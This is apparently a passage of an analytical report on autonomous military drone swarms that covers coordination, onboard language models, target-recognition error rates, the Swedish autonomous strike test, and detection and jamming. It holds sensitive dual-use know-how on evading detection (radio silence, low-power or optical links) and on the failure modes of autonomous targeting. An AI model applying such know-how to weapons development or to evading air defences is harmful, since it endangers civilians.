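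Operators can avoid this problem by dividing the work before launch. In *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments*, Sciacchitano and Van Bossuyt (2026) simulated a search for a person who had fallen from a ship. The drones followed routes planned together in advance, tracked the person with their own cameras, and pooled their estimates only once back within radio range of the ship. The best one-drone design located the person to within 0.83 metres, and the best three-drone design to within 0.55 metres. The researchers concluded that, because accuracy was already high, spending more on drones or cameras mainly protected against failures.

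These drones did not adjust to one another during the flight, so by the definition used earlier they were a well-planned salvo. A salvo may be enough when the search area is small and losses are unlikely.

### When a drone goes silent

A drone that crashes usually sends no warning. Its neighbours stop receiving its signals, as they would if it had flown behind a hill. Taking over its task too soon may leave two drones doing the same job, while waiting too long leaves the job undone.

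Horaira handles the loss of a drone by letting its claim to a place in the pattern expire. Each drone repeats its claim in every message, and its neighbours pass the claim on. The claim weakens with age unless the drone renews it, so after a crash it fades from every drone's table and another drone can take the place. The swarm doesn't need a report of the loss or a count of the remaining drones.

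In the simulation, 34 drones had to form patterns with 34 places. In the hardest setting, each drone's radio reached only ten times the drone's radius, half of all messages failed to arrive, random movements were three times as large as normal, and each drone knew only the nearby part of the pattern. A run succeeded if the drones filled 95% of the places before time ran out.

Under these conditions, 95% of 240 runs succeeded. The success rate was 98% in the first half of the runs and 92% in the second. With different software settings, it rose to 99%. In a separate test of larger groups, the drones formed the pattern in all 24 runs with 300 drones.

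Horaira's method borrows from algorithms inspired by ants, which choose their paths partly by chance and leave scent trails that evaporate. The results give little reason to copy the element of chance, and the fading claims mattered much more than how drones chose their places. A simpler method used the same fading claims but always chose the highest-scoring place and never let drones swap. After equal tuning, it succeeded in at least 99% of runs in the hardest setting. It also restored the pattern faster when the simulation destroyed half the drones, although it did worse on unfamiliar shapes. A third method, in which claims never expired, succeeded in only about 5% of runs.

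Choosing how fast claims should fade is difficult because faster fading would speed up repairs but also make drones with poor reception look dead. In easier radio conditions, Horaira's drones typically took 186 time steps to restore most of the important places after losing half the group, and they spent about 40% of that time waiting for old claims to fade. A central computer that knew about every loss immediately needed 27 steps. At a very short radio range with 80% of messages lost, claims that never expired worked best, succeeding in 97% of runs compared with 77% for Horaira's method.

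Without an external link, operators have to choose the drones' settings before launch, for conditions they can only guess at. In Horaira, settings tuned on two shapes in milder conditions worked well there, but in the hardest conditions the drones never formed a heart, one of those two shapes. With settings chosen by hand, they formed it in 63% of runs in the same conditions.

Horaira also ranks the places in a pattern by importance, so that any number of drones filling the top places will be spread over the whole pattern. If half the drones are lost, the survivors form a coarser version of it. Ranking search cells the same way would let the survivors search the whole area thinly, which may be better than searching half of it thoroughly. But unless the missing drones had shared which cells they had finished, the survivors would have to search those cells again.

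The simulation was flat, had no wind or batteries, and gave the drones their exact positions. The exact positions are an important simplification. If the drones were half a metre wide, as in Horaira's example of scale, their radio range in the hardest setting would be 2.5 metres, and the winning drone in Bavaria was typically wrong about its position by several times that distance. Navigation and task-sharing methods that work in separate tests may therefore fail when combined.

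### Small computers and slow messages

In Horaira's system, each message has an entry for every place in the pattern, so a larger swarm sends longer messages, which take up more radio time. Each drone also has more neighbours within range. With 34 drones, each one heard about 17 neighbours and received nearly 600 entries at every time step. With 300 drones, each heard about 37 neighbours and received around 11,000 entries. Each drone therefore received nearly 20 times as much data in a swarm about nine times as large. The simulation set no limit on bandwidth, so its success with 300 drones does not show that real radios could carry the traffic. Horaira suggests sending only the entries that have recently changed, which would also shorten the transmissions that an enemy might detect.

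Messages can also arrive late. In an outdoor flight with eight vehicles, *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports average delays of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, with every message arriving within a second. Those delays are short enough for dividing up search cells but long for avoiding collisions, because two drones flying towards each other at 15 metres per second each would close the gap by 9 to 18 metres in that time. Drones that fly close together therefore need to sense each other directly.

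Sensing uses computing power that drones also need for other work. *SwarmNxt* (2026) describes four drones that used their cameras to judge distances and avoid obstacles. This took up 95% of each drone's graphics processor and 54% of its main processor, leaving little graphics capacity for tasks such as recognising what the drones were searching for. The flights took place indoors, in an arena with a motion-capture system.

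The limits are tighter still on very small aircraft. Zango and Lan (2026), in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, review drones that weigh less than 50 grams. Only about 5 to 15% of their power is available for electronics, far too little for the computing needed to build a detailed visual map while flying. The weight of added hardware shortens flights more than the electricity it uses. On one common research drone, adding a 4.4-gram computer board raised the power used by the electronics by only about 1.5% but cut flight time by 22%.

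These limits help explain why researchers often leave part of the work on the ground. *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026) presents a formation method in which each drone needs information only from its two nearest neighbours. In a test with five drones over a football field in Toulouse, a ground station did the calculations because of hardware limits. The flight is evidence that the method works, but it did not test a standalone swarm.

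### What small language models add

A language model could let a drone follow instructions written in ordinary words and respond to situations its programmers did not foresee. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models could do this on a computer of the kind a drone might carry. One test question describes a search near an airport in a rising crosswind, with poor satellite reception and 30% of the battery in reserve. The model must choose one of seven actions. The right answer is to fly lower and change the spacing of the search lines, while some of the wrong answers break the height limits.

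The better of two language models answered 68% of the questions correctly and typically took 6.3 seconds for each. The smaller one scored 41% and took 3.9 seconds. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25%. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 95 metres in 6.3 seconds, so the better model might help decide whether to return to base but is too slow to steer around a tree. Models built specifically to choose among fixed options did better, with the best scoring 78%, but those results came from a desktop computer, and three of the four models never ran on the drone-class board. Michelson and colleagues did no flight tests.

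They also found that the better language model answered about one question in nine differently on the desktop computer and the board, even though both used the same model file. When the researchers checked a sample, each machine repeated its own answers. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) warns that identical inputs to a language model can also lead to different swarm behaviour from one run to the next. These differences matter more for a swarm than for a single drone, because drones can't assume that a neighbour with the same information will make the same decision. They would still need to exchange claims, as Horaira's drones do.

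In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), AI models steered a small drone through 100 real flights to approach, follow or search for objects. Two large models followed moving targets well in simulation but lost them in real flight because the radio link added to their delay. A much smaller model with extra training responded in 0.6 seconds and succeeded in 55% of its flights on average. These results favor small, fast models, though the drone still received its commands over a radio link.

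In the wildfire simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, the small onboard model planned inefficient routes and missed survey points when too few drones had to cover a large fire. The larger model on the ground assigned points better than a simple rule that always took the best available pairing of drone and point first, after allowing for each drone's workload. The two-drone example shows how wasteful such a rule can be, and the researchers did not compare the model with an algorithm that finds the best overall assignment.

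*LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and describes a more modest role for language models, in which they turn a person's instructions into tasks and limits. Conventional software then works out the assignments and routes. The survey's list of unsolved problems includes delay, running the models on board and keeping separate drones consistent. *AERIS* (2026) divides the work similarly in a real formation flight. A language model on the ground turns instructions into formation commands, and each drone's own controller keeps it stable.

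Before a standalone swarm takes off, a large model on the ground could do most of the work that Han and colleagues give to language models, and a person can still check the plan.

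## How does a swarm recognise targets, and how often is it wrong?

A person can check a standalone swarm's plan before take-off, but not what the drones later identify as targets. Each drone relies on software that compares its camera picture with examples from training. If few of the vehicles in view are military, software that classifies 98% of vehicles correctly can still be wrong about half of those it flags for attack. A second drone can catch many of these mistakes, but only if it doesn't make the same ones. Real error rates depend heavily on the place, the weather and the kind of target. The Swedish company behind a widely reported test in 2026 gave no error rates in its own account.

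### What the software measures

An image detector is software that finds objects in a picture and labels them. Its developers collect many pictures, draw a box around each object of interest and label it, for example "tank" or "lorry". During training, the software adjusts its internal numbers until its boxes and labels closely match the developers'. In flight, it marks objects in each camera frame and gives each one a label and a score that reflects how closely that patch of the picture resembles the training examples with that label. People set a threshold before the flight, and the software ignores anything that scores lower.

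A score of 0.9 for "tank" may mean roughly a 90% chance that the object is a tank if the picture resembles the training examples, but the score can be misleading on other pictures. Software that was not trained to tell a tank from a combine harvester could give a harvester a high score too. Raising the score required to report a tank removes some of these false alarms, but the software then misses more real tanks.

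The detector also gives no information about what people are doing or why. A lorry looks the same from above whether it carries shells or flour, and a tank looks the same after its crew has climbed out to surrender. Developers could train a detector to find raised arms or a white flag, but people also raise their arms to wave for help, and from a distance an arm may cover only a few pixels. The law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, which often can't be done by appearance alone.

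### Following a target or finding one

Terminal guidance can fail even though it only has to track a target that a person has chosen. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such software for almost two years still called it "raw". It had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away.

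If a drone makes a mistake while following a chosen target, it usually hits something close to that target. A drone that finds its own targets can misidentify any object in its search area, and it may pass thousands. If it flies at 15 metres per second and can't recognise a vehicle from more than 500 metres away, it has at most about 33 seconds to identify the vehicle before flying past.

The two tasks can also overlap. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a Swedish software company's account of its own system, describes a drone that loses sight of its target, flies to where it last saw it and looks for it again. If a similar vehicle has arrived in the meantime, the drone may pursue that one instead, even if a person chose the original target.

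### Why rare targets cause so many false alarms

Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. Its detector catches 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others. (These figures, and those in the calculations that follow, are illustrative and do not describe any real drone.)

The detector flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles. It also flags 2% of the 980 civilian vehicles, which is about 20, so only about half of its 39 alarms are correct. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the detector classifies about 98% of all the vehicles correctly. A program that never flagged anything would also score 98%, because 980 of the 1,000 vehicles are civilian.

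The same detector gives very different results in places where military vehicles are more or less common:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| 2 | About 2 | About 20 | 9% |

A test on a range where most vehicles are targets therefore gives little idea of what would happen on a busy road. The first row might describe an armoured column with some civilian traffic nearby, and the last a town far behind the front, where a standalone swarm could be hunting for a few mobile missile launchers.

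For 95% of its alarms to be correct when 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, the detector could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilian vehicles. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% while it still caught the same share of military vehicles. Raising the alarm threshold alone would not achieve this, because the detector would also miss more military vehicles.

The meaning of a reported error rate also depends on what developers count. A drone's camera may take 30 pictures a second. At that rate, a detector that raises one false alarm in every 10,000 pictures will raise one about every five and a half minutes, and twenty drones searching different places will raise one about every 17 seconds between them. Software can reduce false alarms by waiting until an object has appeared in several pictures in a row, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so a detector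 that mistakes a tractor for a launcher in one will often make the same mistake in the next.

### When several drones agree

A swarm could require two drones to flag a vehicle before either attacks. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Both drones would then wrongly flag a given civilian vehicle only 2% of 2% of the time, or once in 2,500 vehicles, so they would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 980 civilian vehicles on average. Both would flag about 18 of the 20 military vehicles, so about 98% of the swarm's alarms would be right. The only drawback would be one more missed target.

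But drones in a swarm are likely to run copies of the same model. If one copy mistakes an unusual delivery van for a radar vehicle, the other probably will too. If both drones make exactly the same mistakes, the second will confirm all 20 of the first's false alarms.

Most cases would probably fall between these two. Suppose half of one drone's false alarms come from about ten vehicles that every copy of the model mistakes for targets, and the other half come from chance effects such as glare. Requiring two drones to agree would remove nearly all the chance errors but leave the ten shared ones, so about 65% of alarms would be right. A third drone would barely help, since it would make the same ten mistakes.

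| Rule for raising an alarm | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone looks at each vehicle | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| Two must agree, independent errors | 18 | Fewer than 1 | 98% |
| Two must agree, half of false alarms shared | 18 | About 10 | 65% |
| Two must agree, identical errors | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| Any one of five is enough, independent errors | 20 | About 94 | 18% |

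The last row shows how a larger swarm could do worse than a single drone. If five drones look at every vehicle and one alarm is enough for an attack, each extra look gives the detector another chance to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. The swarm would find all 20 military vehicles but also flag 94 civilian ones.

Drones are less likely to make the same errors if they look from different directions or use different sensors. Paint won't fool a thermal camera, for example, though a warm engine may. Differently trained models would also help, as long as they weren't trained on the same pictures. All of this takes time and aircraft. When drones divide up a search area, only one may see a given vehicle, and a second look would mean calling another drone away from its own part of the area.

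Shared errors also tend to cluster. An average of 20 false alarms per 1,000 civilian vehicles might mean none in most towns and hundreds in one where a local firm runs a fleet of lorries that the drones mistake for targets. A swarm that arrived there could keep repeating the mistake, and without an external link nobody could stop it after the first one.

Scaleout offers a training system in which each ground station trains the detector on pictures from its battalion's drones, then shares the changes to the model without sharing the pictures. The system combines these changes into one model and sends it to every station. A unit that meets a new kind of camouflage can thereby help all the others recognise it. But if that unit has labelled its pictures wrongly, the others may receive the error too, and their drones will then agree with one another because they share the same error.

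Drones that pass detections to each other can create false agreement even if they don't share a common model. If drone A reports a missile launcher and drone B copies the report into its own records, both drones list the launcher although only A has seen it. The same could happen between armies. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* says that in a 2026 experiment, a British swarm's findings went to a British server, which immediately shared them with American and Australian servers. Such a network has to record where each report came from, or the three allies may count one mistaken sighting as three.

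### What changes outside the test range

A detector learns from its training pictures, and battlefield conditions rarely match them. Scaleout acknowledges that Arctic surroundings, camouflage and new types of target will make its detector worse. Camouflage mainly makes it miss targets. Decoys cause false detections, because a good copy of a launcher should get a high score. Snow or fog can cause both kinds of error by hiding the details that distinguish one vehicle from another.

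Small changes in both rates can together make the detector's alarms much less reliable. If fog cut the share of military vehicles the detector caught from 95% to 70%, and raised the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flagged from 2% to 5%, the detector would flag 14 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so only 22% of its alarms would be right.

Developers can retrain the software as conditions change. Scaleout's Hellander, quoted in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), warns that without updates such systems may lose their relevance when people need them most. A standalone swarm has to get its last update before launch. Developers also need pictures of rare vehicles, which an enemy has reason to hide. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout has joined with another company, AI Verse, to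 train models partly on synthetic data. Synthetic pictures can show a rare vehicle in weather that nobody has photographed it in, but developers still have to test the trained models on real pictures.

Armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy for a drone to recognise because they look so unlike anything else, according to Calibre Defence's June 2025 article *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. But these targets are scarce at the front line because the Russian and Ukrainian armies keep most of their armour away from it. Both armies use civilian vehicles for much of their transport. A drone would find it very hard to tell which civilian vehicles carry soldiers, even if it were trained on more pictures, unless it saw soldiers in uniform get in.

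An attacker could tell the drones to treat every van near the front as a target. If 10 of 100 vans carried soldiers, drones that recognised vans perfectly would still target 90 vans with no soldiers inside. Those 90 errors would come from the instruction rather than the recognition software.

This makes some strikes hard to interpret. Calibre Defence notes that nobody outside Russia knows what the V2U's developers trained it to attack. When V2U drones reportedly dived towards cars and people in the market place at Velykyi Burluk, the software may therefore have mistaken them for something else or done what its developers intended. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news report based on the New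 York Times, says Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. If petrol stations were on the drone's target list, it may have recognised its target correctly, and the attack would then count as a success in detection rates despite the civilian deaths.

### The Swedish test

In September 2026, news reports described a Swedish drone that had chosen its own target and bombed it. The test took place in January on a snow-covered range. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* ("Without human intervention", 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. People had defined the mission and its limits, and one of them pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood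 by but never took over, and the drone stayed connected throughout.

The limits included a map drawn by a human, according to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the TechRadar article behind the Ukrainian summary. Such a boundary reduces false alarms by restricting which vehicles the detector sees, even if the detector itself is no better. On a closed, snow-covered military range, the area inside the boundary may contain nothing but targets.

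Scaleout, which supplied the software, had published an account in February of a test at Karlskoga. The temperature was −18 °C, and heavy fog made detection difficult. The drone had to recognise a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. It ranked them, chose one and pursued it, searching again when it lost sight of the target. The company names a different aircraft from the one in the news reports and doesn't list an engineering vehicle among the targets, so it may be describing another flight. However, its website, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, links its target detection to the same winter demonstration, run by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, and to ALMA, the drone in the news reports. BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike, according to InternetUA.

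Scaleout reports that the drone located its targets to within one or two metres. That is impressive in fog, but it measures how accurately the drone located objects, not how accurately it identified them. The company gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of runs. Neither its account nor InternetUA's mentions any civilian vehicles on the range, and a test without vehicles the drone should not attack cannot measure how often it would attack one.

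The test shows that one small drone can find, rank and strike a target in winter conditions without a person choosing the target, but it provides very little evidence of reliability. A drone that chose correctly half the time would have a 50% chance of passing a single test. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers would have to show it about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The tests would also need to cover the weather, seasons and local vehicles the detector would meet in use, since photographs of 3,000 cars taken on one sunny afternoon might not reveal errors that occur in other conditions.

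The test also involved only one drone, so it could not show whether several drones would repeat each other's mistakes. Scaleout describes swarm coordination as the next step. In a live-fire test in Florida, also in January, one operator commanded three drones that struck three separate targets (Prus, *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*). The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, so the strikes tested the drones' guidance more than their ability to tell one vehicle from another.

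Woodland would be a harder test than open snow because trees hide parts of a vehicle. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes an experiment by Australian, American and British soldiers in which swarms picked out targets among trees on Salisbury Plain in England. A trial like this could produce the missing numbers if the organisers mixed civilian vehicles with the targets, repeated the flights in different seasons, and counted the targets the drones missed and the civilian vehicles they flagged as targets.

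### Are soldiers any better?

People make these mistakes too. A soldier who has watched drone video for ten hours may miss a vehicle they would have noticed in the first hour, and a frightened or angry soldier may see a threat where there is none. A detector applies the same threshold all night, unaffected by boredom or a desire for revenge. If it made fewer mistakes than the soldiers who would otherwise choose the targets, using it could save civilian lives.

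This argument should be tested properly, but consistency alone doesn't make a detector accurate. A detector that mistakes ambulances for command vehicles will repeat the mistake at any time of day. Soldiers' errors vary more from one person to another, so a second soldier has a better chance of catching them. Soldiers can also use information that isn't in the picture. They may know that a village holds its market on Saturdays, or they can radio a nearby unit and wait for an answer.

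A fair comparison would test soldiers and software on the same flights, with military vehicles as rare as they are where the drones would operate. Some of the soldiers should be tired and under time pressure, because that is when the software is supposed to do better. The soldiers should also be free to ask questions and hold fire, as they would be in practice. Researchers would have to report missed targets and false alarms separately, because a system could beat the soldiers on one by doing much worse on the other.

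They should also test soldiers and software together. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes a drone that took off, searched an area by itself and sent what it detected to soldiers. In the example with 1,000 vehicles, the detector would leave a soldier only 39 to examine. If the soldier confirmed 95% of the military vehicles and rejected 90% of the civilian ones, about 18 military and two civilian vehicles would remain, and 90% of the final choices would be right. The real figure could be lower, since a van that the software misidentifies as military may also look military to a person viewing the same picture. For a swarm that has lost contact, the relevant comparison is still between the soldier's judgement and the software's alone.

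## Are such swarms harder to detect?

A standalone swarm can fly without sending radio signals to the ground, and this silence hides it from receivers that listen for control signals. Other sensors work about as well against it as against drones that transmit, because a silent drone still reflects radar, makes noise, gives off heat and has a visible shape.

People who call such swarms stealthy may also mean that they are harder to jam, trace to a launch site or stop. The swarms have no control link to jam, but an enemy can still jam satellite navigation and the links between drones. The launch site is harder to find. The drones are hard to stop mainly because there are so many of them, and a salvo of the same size would pose most of the same difficulty.

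### What radio silence hides

*Countering the Swarm* (2025), a study of drone defences by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends combining several kinds of sensor so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Only radio receivers depend on the drone or its operator sending a signal.

| Sensor | What it measures | Effect of removing the ground link | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver | Signals from the drone or its operator | Control and video signals disappear; radio between drones may remain | Silent drones, unfamiliar signals |
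| Radar | Echoes of its own radio pulses | Almost none | Small or low-flying drones; its pulses reveal its position |
| Microphone | Noise from propellers and engines | None | Short range, wind, other noise |
| Ordinary camera | Shape and movement | None | Darkness, bad weather, obstructions |
| Infrared camera | Heat | Almost none | Bad weather, obstructions, cool electric motors |

Radio receivers are cheap and light, and they transmit nothing that could expose their users. Most Ukrainian and Russian soldiers carry one, according to CNAS. A simple receiver warns that a drone is near, while more advanced systems compare the signal with a library of known drones and locate the drone and its operator.

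CNAS rates these receivers as ineffective against drones that don't transmit, and *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on acoustic detection, reaches the same conclusion about autonomous drones that "radiate little". Drones outside standalone swarms can transmit just as little, including the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that flies a preset route, and drones on a fibre-optic cable.

Radio silence also removes a clue to what a drone is and who owns it, and defenders already make mistakes about both. In February 2026, American border officials near Fort Bliss, Texas, fired a laser at what they thought was a threatening drone. It may have been a party balloon, according to Scoles in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*. Two weeks later, the US military shot down one of the border agency's drones with a laser.

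### Why a small echo still gives a warning

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. The strength of an echo depends on the target's radar cross section, which Knott's *Radar Cross Section* defines as the projected area of a metal sphere that would return the same echo. For most objects this area varies greatly with the viewing angle, so a drone's echo can strengthen or fade as the drone turns.

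The pulse spreads out on its way to the drone, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Each trip weakens the signal with the square of the distance, so the returning echo weakens with the fourth power. The greatest distance at which a radar can detect a drone therefore varies with the fourth root of the drone's cross section:

range ∝ (cross section)^(1/4)

Detection range varies with the fourth root of a drone's radar cross section, so shrinking the cross section to a tenth reduces the range only to about 56%. A radar that detects one drone at 10 km would detect another with a tenth of the cross section at 5.6 km. If both fly towards the radar at 30 metres per second, the warning time falls from about five and a half minutes to just over three. Halving the range would require a sixteenfold reduction in cross section.

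This calculation assumes the same radar, a clear view and no unwanted echoes. In practice, birds, trees and buildings also reflect the pulses, and a radar designed for fast jets may filter out anything small and slow. Because the Earth curves, low-flying drones also stay below a radar's horizon until they are fairly close (Kaszeta, 2026, *A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system*).

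By the standard formula, a radar 10 metres above flat ground has a clear line of sight to a drone flying at 50 metres only within about 42 km, because of the Earth's curve. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the limit is about 255 km. This limit matters most for larger drones, whose echoes are strong enough to detect that far away. A very small drone has a weak echo, so it usually has to be much closer than the horizon for a ground radar to detect it.

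Removing the link to the ground changes none of this, because replacing a radio with a computer leaves a drone's size, shape and materials much the same.

### Listening for propellers

Microphones detect a drone by the noise of its propellers and, on larger models, its engine. They don't need a clear view of the drone, and Fraunhofer IDMT's *Reliable acoustic drone detection* (2025) describes the institute's own system as one that "hears around corners". But microphones have a shorter range than radar, and wind or traffic can drown out the drone.

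Ukraine makes up for the sensors' short range by using many of them. Its Sky Fortress network reportedly has 14,000 to 15,000 sensors, each with a microphone in a small dish that concentrates the sound. Workers mount them on radio towers, telephone poles and similar high points, and software combines the recordings to locate and follow drones. Kaszeta puts the cost of an early sensor at under $1,000, so 15,000 would have cost less than $15 million, not counting installation and networking.

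Developers originally designed Sky Fortress to detect Shaheds, which have loud engines. Lithuania is now testing a version that also picks up radio signals. The trial will assess how well the system detects and identifies low-flying drones, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania tests Ukrainian SkyFortress drone detection system* (2026). A month before the announcement, Italian jets shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time.

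Small battery-powered drones are quieter, but some evidence from the front suggests that microphones can often detect them. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) describes software trained on nine-second recordings from Ukraine. It was tested on recordings made in combat zones the following spring, at places that were new to the software. The best version detected a small drone in 74% of the recordings that contained one, and 93% of its alarms were correct.

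The small drones in the test included radio-controlled and fibre-optic models. The researchers grouped them together because people often can't tell the two types apart by ear. They report no separate result for the fibre-optic drones, but the study supports the idea that a drone without a radio still makes a recognisable noise.

The software detected 97% of the drones in recordings from the previous winter, which the researchers had used to adjust it, but a much smaller share in a new season and new places. It was also worse at recognising drones that sounded far away. About half of the test recordings from the frontline microphones contained a drone, but on a quiet night far fewer would, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

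All three researchers have ties to Zvook, the Ukrainian acoustic detector maker that supplied the data. But they report their software's misses as well as its successes, which most announcements about drone defences don't do.

### A few pixels at two kilometres

Cameras can show what a drone is and sometimes whether it carries a weapon, but only at short range. If a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 4,000 pixels, a drone half a metre wide covers about ten pixels at 200 metres and one at 2 km. A zoom lens would help, but it would narrow the view, so the operator would need to know where to point it. *EventRadar* (2026) develops a camera-based detector meant to recognise drones too far away for their shape to be visible.

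Infrared cameras detect heat, so they work in darkness. Small drones are hard for them to detect because electric motors give off far less heat than a jet engine. CNAS notes that heat-seeking missiles are less effective against small drones for the same reason. A standalone drone's extra computer would, if anything, produce a little more heat.

No sensor does everything, so defenders use one to direct another. A microphone picks up a possible drone, then a radar or camera searches that part of the sky and confirms what it is. Without radio receivers, defenders have one fewer way to start this process.

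### Twenty chances to notice one drone

A group of drones gives defenders more chances to detect it than a single drone does. If a sensor has a 10% chance of detecting each drone that passes, independently of the others, it has about an 88% chance of detecting at least one drone in a group of 20 (1 − 0.9^20).

In practice the chances are rarely independent, because the same hill or fog can hide the whole group. Suppose the sensor has a 50% chance of detecting each drone on one night in five and no chance on the other four, which still averages 10%. The probability of detecting at least one of the 20 drones is then only about 20%. If the sensor always detects either the whole group or none of it, the probability is 10%, the same as for a single drone.

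One detection may be enough to raise the alarm but not to stop the attack. If the sensor has an independent 10% chance of detecting each of the 20 drones, it would detect two on average, and the probability of detecting ten or more is below one in 100,000. The defenders would know an attack was coming but not where most of the drones were.

Drones that fly close together also produce a stronger combined signal. If a radar can't separate 20 identical drones, their combined echo is on average 20 times as strong as one drone's. By the same fourth-root rule, the radar can detect the group about 2.1 times as far away, though the operator may not be able to count the drones. Sound travels only from the drones to the microphone, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. In ideal conditions, a microphone could pick up 20 drones about 4.5 times as far away as one, but wind, background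 noise and absorption by the air would reduce that advantage.

These calculations apply to a salvo as much as to a swarm, because 20 silent drones are easier to notice than one, whether or not they coordinate.

### Messages inside the swarm

A swarm that sends nothing to the ground may still send many messages between its drones. In Horaira's simulation, each drone broadcast its claims at every time step. An enemy could detect such messages and take bearings on their source without decoding them. Drones that stay silent avoid this risk, but they coordinate less well and may do the same job twice.

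The drones could transmit at lower power. Cutting the power to a tenth reduces the distance at which a given receiver can detect the signal to about 32% of the original distance, because the signal travels only one way. But the drones' own receivers lose the same share of their range, so the swarm can communicate only over shorter distances.

A note from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes other ways to make transmissions harder to detect or locate, including directional antennas, short bursts, and signals spread over many frequencies. A message must still be strong enough for the other drones to distinguish it from background noise. The note suggests that quantum sensors could eventually let drones use much weaker signals. An enemy with equally sensitive receivers could presumably detect them too.

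Drones could also communicate by light. A narrow beam is much harder to intercept or jam than a radio broadcast, and it can carry more data. In a 2025 NATO exercise, two ships kept up a laser link over 15 km and sent more than ten live video streams at once, even in rain and fog, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. But a small drone can't carry equipment as large as a ship can, and a swarm would need more than one link.

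Each drone in a swarm may have many neighbours, about 17 in Horaira's simulation of 34 drones. A radio broadcast can reach all of them at once, but a narrow beam reaches only the drone it points at, and only if nothing is in the way. According to the Hoover Institution, optical links between drones are still at an early stage, and the optical links already in use mainly connect drones to the ground.

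The note proposes a simpler arrangement that could be ready sooner, in which one expensive drone directs many cheap ones that carry only optical receivers. The cheap drones would send nothing, but they couldn't report what they had found, and the lead drone would have to detect any crashes itself.

Even drones that exchange no messages may send out signals. Some use radar or a laser to measure the distance to their neighbours or the ground, and suitable sensors can detect these signals.

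Radio receivers are also improving. Older systems mainly look for signals that match their libraries of known signals, so they may miss a new type of radio link between drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* describes software that scans a wide range of frequencies and also flags unfamiliar signals. Its maker, DroneShield, planned to release it from the second half of 2026. However, many unfamiliar signals have nothing to do with drones, and the software can't detect a drone that transmits nothing.

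### Is the "dark drone" a myth?

The industry calls drones that send no detectable radio signals "dark". *The Reports of My Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated*, an opinion article by Adams, has a section on "the dark drone myth". Adams is a former FBI bomb technician who now works for DroneShield, so he has a commercial interest in showing that radio detection still has a future.

Adams agrees that radio receivers can't detect drones that don't transmit radio signals, but he disputes that this makes radio detection obsolete. He argues that the vast majority of recreational and commercial drones still have a pilot on a radio link, and that defenders should combine radio receivers with radar, cameras and microphones.

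That advice is reasonable for an airport or a football stadium, where the intruder is likely to be an ordinary drone from a shop, but it is less useful to an army. A Ukrainian operator in one part of the Kharkiv region estimated that fibre-optic drones make up 90% of Russian attacks there. If that is right, receivers that detected every radio-controlled drone would still miss nine attacks in ten. Drones without radio links are already common, so both sides of the argument can make their case without citing standalone swarms.

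Companies that sell other sensors have the opposite commercial interest, since radio-silent drones give customers a reason to buy microphones or radars. But the evidence for the gap in radio detection doesn't depend on any company's claims. CNAS and Adams largely agree on what the receivers can do. How much the gap matters depends on which drones a defender expects.

### What an enemy can still jam

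Jamming the control link does not affect a standalone swarm, because the swarm flies without one. This is the strongest of the four claims, but it applies only to this kind of jamming.

Many silent drones still use satellite navigation. Jamming can stop them from receiving the signal, and a false signal can send them to the wrong place. CNAS reports that Russian GPS jamming kept most American-made drones in Ukraine from operating effectively. A drone with inertial sensors and a stored map can navigate without the signal, but the extra equipment raises its price, and matching the terrain to the map works poorly over open fields.

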